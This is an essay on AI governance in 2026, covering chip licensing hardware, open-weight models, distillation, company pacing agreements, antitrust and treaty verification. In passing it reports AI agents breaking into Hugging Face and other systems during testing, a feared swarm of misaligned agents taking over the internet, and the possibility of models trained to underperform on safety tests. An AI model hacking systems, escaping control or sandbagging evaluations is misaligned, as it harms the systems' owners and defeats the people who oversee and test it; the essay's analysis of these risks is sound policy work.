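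Some researchers would go further and build chips that stop working unless their owner keeps a licence up to date. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that inspects the data and instructions going in and out. Opening the enclosure would erase the chip's secret keys and could also destroy the chip. The second processor could block the chip unless the owner installed an update about every three months. It could also require a valid licence for any computation above a certain size.

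A licence of this kind would make smuggled chips far less useful, since they would soon stop working. It would also let officials intervene during training. If licences lasted three months, a 96-day run would need at least one renewal, which the licensing body could refuse if the developer had broken its safety commitments.

Officials or hackers could do a lot of damage with the same power. Under ordinary export controls, officials lose most of their influence over a chip once it has left the country, but with renewable licences they could threaten to switch off a foreign government's data centres years after it bought the chips. They could also punish a domestic company that had criticised them. The order against Fable 5 affected one company's models, but a refusal to renew chip licences could stop every model in a data centre, including open-weight ones. A hacker who stole the licensing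 body's keys might be able to do the same.

Petrie and colleagues suggest that the power to set the rules could lie with anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states. If three states out of five had to approve each licence renewal, no single government could switch off a rival's chips, but any three could refuse to renew the other two's licences. Requiring all five to agree would be worse, because any one state could switch off the others' chips. A better protection would be to let chips run some kinds of work permanently without a licence, which Petrie and colleagues include among their possible basic rules. A hospital could then keep using an existing model while its government argued over a new training run.

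None of this exists yet in a secure enough form. The researchers are confident some version is feasible, but expect early versions to compromise on security and on how complicated the rules can be. The enclosures would have to withstand attacks by governments that physically possess the chips. Chips already in use would lack these enclosures, so licences would have little effect until developers needed newer hardware.

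### Downloading a model instead of training one

An organisation without enough chips to train a frontier model can download an open-weight one that is only a few months behind. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* (2026) reports a comparison of open-weight and proprietary models by the engineer Sebastian Raschka, who uses a fixed index of benchmarks. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, had a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when the Kimi model came out, and it grows every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model.

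The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months as of October. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, found a gap of four to seven months for two slightly older models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

These gaps limit what a developer can achieve by keeping a dangerous model from the public. Anthropic gave Mythos to selected defenders in April 2026. If open-weight models were six to seven months behind, attackers could expect to download something similar in October or November. In tests that Epoch AI published in late October, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six Firefox releases from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. The attacks cost roughly $1,000 each.

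Users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, and some models have few to begin with. SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or hazardous biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

Chips still limit who can run the largest open-weight models. The weights of Kimi K3 take up about 1.56 terabytes, and one recommended setup uses at least 64 AI chips, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware). That is more hardware than most individuals can obtain. But 64 H100s would be less than a tenth of what the November rule lets even a Chinese company rent without a licence. Chip controls can therefore do little to stop a small group of attackers from running such a model, though they can limit how many customers a company serves.

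### Learning from a stronger model's answers

Distillation lets a developer copy some of a stronger closed model's abilities without its weights. The developer sends that model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The developer's model learns from worked solutions, which avoids much of the trial and error of reinforcement learning.

Suppose a developer collects a million answers averaging 5,000 tokens. At an assumed price of $20 per million tokens, the answers would cost $100,000. One pass of training on them would take about 6 × 10²¹ operations for a model with 200 billion active parameters, or less than six hours on 750 advanced chips. Neither the price nor the chip rules would be much of an obstacle. But the developer would first need a capable model of its own, and pretraining one of this size on 20 trillion tokens takes about 4,000 times as many operations.

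On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In talks in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict its use to build competing models, so a customer who uses it that way may be breaking a contract.

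The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Kimi K3 fits the second view better. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi argues that its developer clearly distilled Claude, but the model is also the largest open-weight one so far, with 2.8 trillion parameters, and it is about as capable overall as the earlier trend in Chinese models would predict.

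American developers can try to block distillation by checking customers' identities and looking for suspicious patterns of use. But someone who spreads a million questions over 1,000 accounts sends only 1,000 from each, which looks like ordinary business use. Stricter limits would inconvenience many honest users.

### Time gained and rivals encouraged

Supporters of chip controls mostly argue that the controls gain time even if some chips get through. Moonshot, one of the leading open-weight developers, expects the interval between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If that is right, a ban on renting out those chips could delay its releases by many months. Defenders could use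 that time to repair software, but only if they knew which flaws to fix.

Opponents reply that the controls create the competitors they are meant to hold back. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman who voted for strict controls on American satellites in 1998 writes that they led foreign manufacturers to develop satellites without American parts and advertise them as free of American restrictions. He sees the same thing happening with Huawei, which shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. Nvidia, which has a commercial interest in selling chips, makes a similar argument.

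Huawei is growing, but counting chips overstates its growth if each chip is slower. If a Huawei chip did a third of an H200's work, 572,000 of them would equal about 190,000 H200s, less than a quarter of the number BIS approved for China between December and May. On that assumption, selling the H200s would have given Chinese developers far more computing power in the short run than Huawei did. In the long run, a protected home market could help Huawei improve its chips and win customers abroad. People who expect the greatest dangers from AI within two or three years therefore have more reason to support the controls than those who expect a rivalry lasting decades.

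The controls also affect countries that are not competing in AI. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists Afghanistan, Haiti, Eritrea and the Democratic Republic of the Congo among the restricted countries. Few companies there want to rent more than 750 advanced chips, so the November limit has little direct effect on them. But a cloud provider may turn away small customers from these countries to avoid the paperwork.

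Belfield's proposed chip treaty could exclude more countries, because it would bar a state from importing advanced chips unless an international agency had certified its AI regulation. A poor country might not be able to afford a regulator that met the standard. Under the proposal, the agency would also share AI's benefits, which could include paying for such regulators.

The November rule already treats local and American buyers differently in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. A university in Jakarta now needs an American licence to import advanced chips, but an American company can install the same chips there if its supplier files a monthly report.

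## Agreements between companies to slow down

In 2026 the leaders of several American companies said that their industry was moving too fast, yet the companies kept releasing new models, in large part because of competition. In July, senior staff at several leading developers signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. A developer that slows down alone risks losing customers to its rivals, and doing so makes the world little safer if a rival builds the same dangerous model a few months later.

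### A table for two developers

Suppose two equally strong developers, A and B, each choose between slowing down to work on safety and racing ahead. Each number below is a company's payoff, meaning how good the outcome is for that company, counting both profit and the risk of disaster. The payoff for racing while the other slows down is *x*.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3 for each | 0 for A, *x* for B |
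| A races | *x* for A, 0 for B | 1 for each |

If *x* is 4, A does better by racing whatever B does. Racing gets A 4 instead of 3 if B slows, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1, although both would get 3 if they slowed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to slow down doesn't help much, because each company gains by breaking it. A penalty would help if it lowered the payoff from racing by more than 1, because each company would then do better by slowing whatever the other did.

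If *x* is 2, A still prefers to race if B races, but it prefers to slow down if B slows down, because 3 is more than 2. Mutual slowing is then stable as long as each company trusts the other to slow down. If A thinks B will slow with probability *p*, slowing is worth 3*p* to A and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so A should slow when *p* is above one half. Evaluators who could confirm that a rival had slowed down might be enough to get both companies to slow, without any penalty.

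Companies also face each other again with every new model. Even when *x* is 4, a company that breaks an agreement gains only 1 in the first round, and it loses 2 in every later round if its rival races in return. The company does better by keeping the agreement if it values each round at least a third as much as the one before. But the threat of retaliation doesn't deter cheating if nobody would notice it, or if a company could win the whole contest in a single round of racing.

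### How much a lead is worth

The value of *x* depends partly on whether a small lead grows. Recursive self-improvement could make it grow, because each round of improvement produces larger gains than the last, as Mint's *How artificial intelligence got better at building itself* explains. If nothing slowed this process, a company two months ahead could soon be far ahead, and racing alone would be very valuable.

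Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* argues that AI can produce its own training material in mathematics and coding, where answers are easy to check, but may need data from people and real use to improve at other work. If so, a lead in AI research would turn into a lead in other areas only slowly, and rivals could catch up.

METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, but this isn't conclusive because Anthropic's rivals use AI in their research too. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, written by an OpenAI employee in a personal capacity, reports a further doubt, that spending on compute may explain much of the gain, since Anthropic's spending has grown even faster than its models' capabilities.

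The chance of a disaster that hurts the winner also matters. Suppose winning the race is worth 5 to a company if all goes well and −5 if there is a disaster. With a 10% chance of disaster, racing alone is worth 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 5 = 4. With a 30% chance, it is worth 2. A company that believes the chance is 10% will race even if its rival slows down. A rival that believes it is 30% would have liked to slow down, but then has to race to avoid getting 0. Two companies with the same interests can therefore fail to agree just because they estimate the danger differently.

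Amodei (2026) believes that a careful company can also gain by going first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He writes that those companies then become much more interested in the practices. If such gains raised the payoff for slowing down alone above 1, slowing down would beat racing even against a rival that raced. So far the effect is easier to see for practices that demand little of a company than for long delays. When Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators in September, OpenAI promised the same.

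### The calls to slow down in 2026

In June Anthropic said the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that the company had reportedly filed for a stock market listing days earlier.

Over the following months, two companies slowed down on their own for short periods. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning after its agents broke into Hugging Face, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after incidents of its own, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, at what it called a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control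 Question*. These pauses show that a company can tolerate slowing down for a few weeks, particularly after a public accident, but they are weaker evidence that it could do so for a year.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) called on the whole industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to improve its models more slowly. He wrote that AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer, and that this could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as badly aligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the internet.

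Amodei saw little point in slowing down in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He now thinks that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. Under his plan, each company would first give evaluators the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would next agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, governments would seek an agreement that includes authoritarian states.

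Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, all expressed support, but not all for the same thing. Musk thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Altman accepted a slower pace than might otherwise be possible. He said OpenAI now writes a safety case before any reinforcement learning run that it expects to make a model much more capable, according to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*.

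President Trump dismissed the idea, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The White House Accord he signed later that month provided for outside auditors but set no limit on speed. Ten days after Amodei's essay, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Sol minutes later, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

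In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei outlined a law that would require developers to assess risks before training a frontier model, submit to outside testing, admit evaluators, and observe a waiting period before using a new model to build the next. An agency could also block a model that was too capable for its safeguards, even if it posed no imminent danger. He still considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because a pause would delay the benefits.

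OpenAI published its own proposal the same day, building on Jakub Pachocki's idea of common capability thresholds measured partly by pretraining loss. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the proposal relies on an agreement between companies and does not say who would verify it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Such an agreement might hold if *x* is 2, but the companies would need something closer to Amodei's law if *x* is 4.

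### Six weeks, 14 days and 90 days

Anthropic has postponed pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It has used the time to move staff to security and alignment, build restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Amodei calls the delay substantial because leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

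The delay limits recursive self-improvement by making the next model available later, which gives people more time to prepare. It postpones the process once but doesn't slow it afterwards. Anthropic could also use the idle chips to improve its existing models through reinforcement learning.

The waiting period is meant to slow the loop in which AI models help develop their successors. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on future models, except for safety work, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could extend. He compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

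Suppose a model takes 180 days to build its successor and each new generation halves the building time. The times would be 180, 90, 45, 22.5 days and so on, which never add up to more than 360 days, so in theory an unlimited number of generations would fit into a year. A fixed wait before each round of building prevents this, because the wait doesn't shrink when the models get faster.

| Wait | Most generations possible in a year | Generations finished in the first year of the example |
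|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | No limit |
| 14 days | 26 | 3 |
| 60 days | 6 | 1 |
| 90 days | 4 | 1 |

The table exaggerates the effect, because staff and older models can continue research during the wait. Claude already writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems. But people would have at least two weeks to study each new model before it influenced its successor, and two or three months under the proposed law.

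Developers might get around such a law in two ways. It would cover only models that are "significantly" more capable, so a developer could try to avoid the wait by making many small improvements. Officials could prevent this by measuring the total gain from a fixed reference model. Safety work also overlaps with other research, so a company could label a project as safety even if it also improves capability. For example, a better method of scoring a model's answers can make the model both more honest and more capable.

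The essay in Hyperdimensional argues against limiting AI's use in AI research too broadly. It supports laws that keep people in control of AI development, but warns that fear of AI improving itself in a runaway loop could lead governments to restrict the ordinary use of AI to improve AI, which would harm growth and national security. A rule that covers only the newest models for a set number of days would address much of this objection, but a long wait that is repeatedly extended would not.

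### Doubts about the plan

Outsiders cannot easily tell a deliberate delay from a missed deadline. Critics quoted by Freedom Bunker accuse Anthropic of falling behind and calling it restraint. In its October prospectus, the company had disclosed a postponement of more than a month and said the purpose was to better protect its model weights. Investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus, which makes the explanation more credible but doesn't prove that Anthropic could have started training in November.

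Embedded evaluators could check training plans and records of chip use, and search the logs for work that a new model did during its 14 days. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi finds that developers have not given evaluators everything employees can see, partly because they want to protect trade secrets. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. An evaluator that earns $200 million a year from a company has a strong reason to keep it happy.

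Anthropic also judges its own progress. It will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January, and it can shorten or drop the 14-day wait. It has changed a commitment before. In 2023 it promised to define its fourth level of safety measures, including early-warning tests, before it reached the third. It had not published those tests when it released Claude Opus 4 under the third level in May 2025, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had already replaced the old policy.

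Amodei concedes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, so he wants a law. The entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam, also quoted by Freedom Bunker, answers that the plan includes no way to restrain the officials. Congress could require published criteria and quick court review, which would reduce but not eliminate the risk that officials misuse their power.

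Smaller companies suspect that the rules would protect market leaders. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, described Amodei's September proposal as an effort by established companies to shape regulation, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition worsens the risks but doubts that the industry should police itself, and notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race.

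Whether a waiting period favours the leader depends on who has to wait. If only models that advance the frontier trigger it, companies behind the leader can keep working while the leader waits. The leader keeps its place if every large model triggers the wait, because all the companies building them must wait too. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) includes the complaint that Anthropic's draft law would cover models trained with 10²⁵ operations, when today's frontier models use about 10²⁷. Jared Kaplan's later figures for Anthropic's own models weaken that complaint, and the draft applies only to large developers.

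Chinese developers would not have to obey an American waiting period. Amodei puts the American lead at 6 to 12 months at most. If a company trained two frontier models a year and lost 90 days of progress on each, it would lose about six months a year, enough to erase a six-month lead. The actual loss would be smaller because research would continue during the wait. But Sebastian Raschka's comparison of released models puts the best Chinese model only about three months behind.

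Amodei's answer is to lengthen the lead with stricter chip controls. If the leading American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would also have fewer strong models to distil. These replies are stronger for a delay of a few weeks than for one that an agency keeps extending.

### The antitrust problem

American law lets a company slow down by itself, but competitors that agree to slow down together may be breaking the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that courts may treat such an agreement as a plan to restrict output or innovation. Good intentions are a poor defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, even though the society argued that price competition would endanger public safety.

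On 18 September 2026, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They argue that the companies agreed to slow development when their leaders endorsed Amodei's essay on 12 September, and that customers would get less for their money. They say that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous" (CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). They don't object to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking Congress for regulation (AP, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026).

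The plaintiffs will have to prove that the companies had an agreement. Public praise for an essay is weak evidence of one, especially when two of the companies released rival models ten days later. But an agreement to restrain trade can be illegal even if nobody keeps it, so a lawyer advising these companies would be cautious about any private meeting on the pace of training.

In his September essay, Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by October AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that wanted both new regulations and an exemption. OpenAI's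 chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver and said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks.

Most of the current and former antitrust officials quoted in Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* think existing law leaves companies enough room to collaborate on safety. Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that the law doesn't prohibit genuine work on safety. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, offered to meet any developer with a concrete concern, and the department is reportedly considering new guidance. One model for such guidance is a 2014 statement by the two federal antitrust agencies, which assured companies that they could generally share technical information about cyberattacks.

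Such guidance would let developers share jailbreaks, incident reports and testing methods. It would probably not cover an agreement on how fast to train or when to release a model, because the 2014 statement concerned technical threats, not output or business plans. Companies can ask the Justice Department to review a particular plan in advance, but a favourable answer doesn't stop private customers from suing, as the four subscribers did.

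OpenAI's proposed thresholds are more exposed to this problem than Amodei's law, even though Anthropic asked for a waiver. Developers that set a common limit on their models' abilities are agreeing with competitors about what to sell, whereas developers can each obey a waiting period set by Congress without making any such agreement.

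## Agreements between states

An American law that made developers wait between models would not bind a company in Beijing. Amodei's plan for slowing down therefore ends with an agreement between governments, including authoritarian ones. Such an agreement is harder to enforce than a law because no court can make the United States or China keep a promise. Each government has to find out for itself whether the other is complying, so the scope of an agreement depends largely on how well they can check.

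| What governments would do | What each would have to find out about the others | What exists so far |
|---|---|---|
| Share information | Whether warnings are prompt and complete | A US-Chinese channel for AI incidents, and a UN scientific panel |
| Set common standards | Whether each country's rules match and its officials enforce them | Summit declarations, and a proposed G20 compact |
| Draw red lines | Whether anyone has crossed one | A loose US-Chinese understanding on military decisions |
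| Limit who trains the largest models | Where the chips are and what they are computing | No agreement |
| Build the models jointly | Whether a member is also building one alone | No agreement |

### Declarations since 2023

In November 2023, 28 governments, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration at a British summit. They acknowledged the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and promised joint research, according to Tech Monitor's *Governments agree Bletchley Declaration on AI safety at UK summit*. Star Tribune's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance* reported that binding regulation was not among the summit's goals. The summit's most practical result was a promise by leading companies to give governments deeper access to their models for testing.

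At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 27 governments and the EU signed a ministerial statement, and 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, according to Jackson and colleagues. The companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk. The commitments include no penalty for breaking that promise, and SaferAI's low scores for developers' frameworks suggest that companies have kept it unevenly.

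Later summits focused less on safety. In Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain declined. A year later both joined a declaration in New Delhi, which dealt mainly with spreading AI's benefits and left safety measures voluntary.

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, a treaty that opened for signature in September 2024, binds the states that ratify it. It requires them to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI. But it excludes national defence, lets states exempt national security work, and lets each state choose whether to apply its obligations directly to private companies or deal with them in another way. A state could ratify it without limiting how its companies train frontier models.

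The United Nations has concentrated on evidence. Its scientific panel of 40 experts, which has no power to regulate, published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, days before governments met in Geneva for the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. A full assessment is due in 2027, according to Capital FM's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Understanding and Regulation*. The panel warned that by the time the evidence on a danger is clear, it may be too late to act. More than 40 governance frameworks and sets of ethical guidelines already exist, but governments and companies have rarely tested whether they work (WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026)).

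### A hotline between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a mismatch between the technical experts Washington sent and the political and foreign policy officials Beijing sent. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

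Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to restart talks on AI. In September they set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that neither side had explained which incidents would justify using the channel. By mid-November, public statements still had not specified who would staff it or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

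A channel like this could still keep one country from mistaking a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack by the other, a risk that a Chinese expert quoted by aisafetychina warns about. Suppose the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had broken into a Chinese bank instead. Beijing would have wanted to know within hours whether the American government was behind it. But a hotline is only as useful as the incident reporting within each country. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing, so for those days Washington would have had nothing to report.

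On 19 November Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that both sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). China's state news agency described Xi's position more generally, as a wish to keep AI under human control (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). Even Bessent's more specific version would allow very little human review, since an officer who approves a list of 500 targets in an hour is "involved" but has about seven seconds for each. Neither government could easily check how much time the other's officers take.

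Campaigners want firmer red lines. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including several Nobel laureates, called on governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do or be used for. The bans on chemical and biological weapons are precedents. Less than four weeks before the deadline, the Shenzhen understanding is about as close as the two leading AI powers have come to such an agreement.

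### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, which Britain will chair in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails. People should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. And AI should benefit the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

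Britain's AISI had advised Burnham in a letter that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. If that is right, no developer could yet show that its next generation of models meets the first guardrail. A government that signed the compact in good faith would have to hold some models back until the techniques improved. The published proposal does not mention this.

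The compact also faces political obstacles. The G20 works by consensus and does not make binding law. President Trump hosts this year's summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. In September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026). *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reports that his administration had decided to press G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies. Yet the White House Accord, also from September, provides for outside auditors, so Trump might accept the guardrail on independent checks if it required no new institution.

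AISI has promised to publish proposed technical standards before the Miami summit. Leaders would sign the compact in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027. METR estimated in October that Anthropic was improving its models at twice the old pace. If that continues, the year between the Miami summit and the signing will bring roughly two years of progress at the old pace. Burnham has conceded that the world cannot wait that long to act.

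### How nuclear inspectors work

In spring 2023 three of OpenAI's founders, including Sam Altman, proposed an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres soon supported the idea. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), the search for a single global institution had faded within a year, partly because AI poses too many different problems. The comparison is still useful because nuclear inspectors have spent decades checking promises between governments that distrust each other.

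A state that has renounced nuclear weapons first declares its nuclear material and facilities to the agency. Inspectors visit, measure the material and compare the results with the operator's records. What entered a plant, minus what left it, should equal what is still there. Between visits, inspectors rely on seals and cameras. They look above all for the loss of a "significant quantity", which for plutonium is 8 kilograms, roughly enough for a first bomb. If material is missing and the state cannot explain why, the agency's board can refer the case to the UN Security Council, which, unlike the agency, can impose sanctions.

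This method failed in Iraq, which ran a secret weapons programme alongside its inspected facilities until the Gulf War of 1991. The agency then drew up an additional protocol. States that accept it disclose more of their activities and let inspectors visit undeclared places and collect dust, which can carry traces of uranium or plutonium.

### Counting chips instead of plutonium

Chips are the closest equivalent in AI to plutonium, because few companies can make them and inspectors can count them. Belfield proposes a registry that identifies every advanced chip and records its owner, with random audits of chips' locations. Suppose a country declares a million chips and secretly moves 30,000 of them, enough for a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 96 days. An inspector who asks to see 100 registered chips, picked at random, has a 95% chance (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰) of finding at least one missing.

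The audit would miss chips that never entered the registry, for instance because the country made them itself. Inspectors would have to look for the data centre that houses them. With cooling and networking, an advanced chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, so 30,000 would need 42 megawatts, about as much as 35,000 American homes use. Intelligence agencies can find sites of that size, though many ordinary data centres are as large. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds a year, the same ability would need about 3,300 chips and 5 megawatts after two years, and the site would be much easier to hide.

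An inspector who finds the chips cannot tell from that whether they are training a model or serving customers, and neither activity leaves a physical trace. The inspector could ask for the training log, which should include copies of the weights saved during training. Starting from one saved copy and repeating the logged steps should produce the next saved copy. Repeating a random 1% of a 10²⁶-operation run would take about 300 chips for the same 96 days. But the inspector would learn how the developer trains its models, which a rival government would like to know.

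Petrie and colleagues would avoid this by using sealed processors beside the chips to sign limited statements, such as that a model took less than a certain amount of computation to train, without revealing the exact figure or technical details. The same processors could confirm a model's score on a safety test without revealing the model. Governments would have to trust the hardware, so the researchers want its design to be public. They concede that nobody has a good way to rule out that a developer trained the model to do badly on the test.

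Training algorithms and copies of model weights are almost impossible to inspect. An engineer can memorize a better algorithm and take it elsewhere. If a plant loses 8 kilograms of plutonium, its stock falls by that amount, but copying a model leaves the original intact. An agreement that relied on counting would therefore have to come into force before the dangerous weights existed, or at least before anyone had copied them.

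### What states received for giving up the bomb

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 gave most countries a reason to accept inspections. It let five states keep the nuclear weapons they had already tested. All other members promised never to acquire any and to admit the IAEA's inspectors. In return, they kept the right to civilian nuclear technology, with help from other members, and the five promised to negotiate towards disarmament. About 190 states joined. India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out and built weapons. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

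The nuclear bargain depends on separating peaceful uses from military ones, and that separation is less clear in AI. A power station cannot explode like a bomb, and the fuel in most reactors is not enriched enough to make one. But a model that can help design a vaccine may also be able to help design a pathogen. A country that gave up training frontier models would want to use other countries' models, and the most useful ones might also be the most dangerous.

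Access to a model is also much easier to withdraw than access to fuel. A reactor typically runs for 18 months or more between refuellings, which gives a government time to find another supplier. Anthropic's foreign customers lost access to Claude Fable 5 within hours of a letter from the US Commerce Secretary. Manthorpe writes in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that the shutdown caused a "major panic" among people outside the United States who work on AI policy.

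The sealed processors might also help with agreements between states. Petrie and colleagues describe an arrangement in which a leading developer's model runs on chips that another state controls. That state could use the model privately, and nobody could cut off its access, but it could not copy the weights or remove the safeguards. This would be a better offer than a customer account. Any country can already download an open-weight model that is only a few months behind the best on general benchmarks, so the offer would have to be better than that too.

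### Halting, sharing or certifying

Supporters of a treaty to stop superintelligence argue that no safeguard will be good enough in time. An essay in Persuasion argues for a global moratorium and cites the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos as evidence that governments are failing to keep up. Such a treaty needs the strongest verification of all, because a single government that cheated might gain a decisive advantage. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* questions whether Washington would accept a freeze without a way to confirm Beijing's compliance.

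Inspectors would have to find a secret training run before it finished. If they had a 30% chance of finding one in any month, they would catch a three-month run about 66% of the time and a one-month run only 30% of the time. Supporters of a halt could make it credible by holding a trial in which each side hides a few test clusters and the other tries to find them, since a good result would be better evidence than any declaration.

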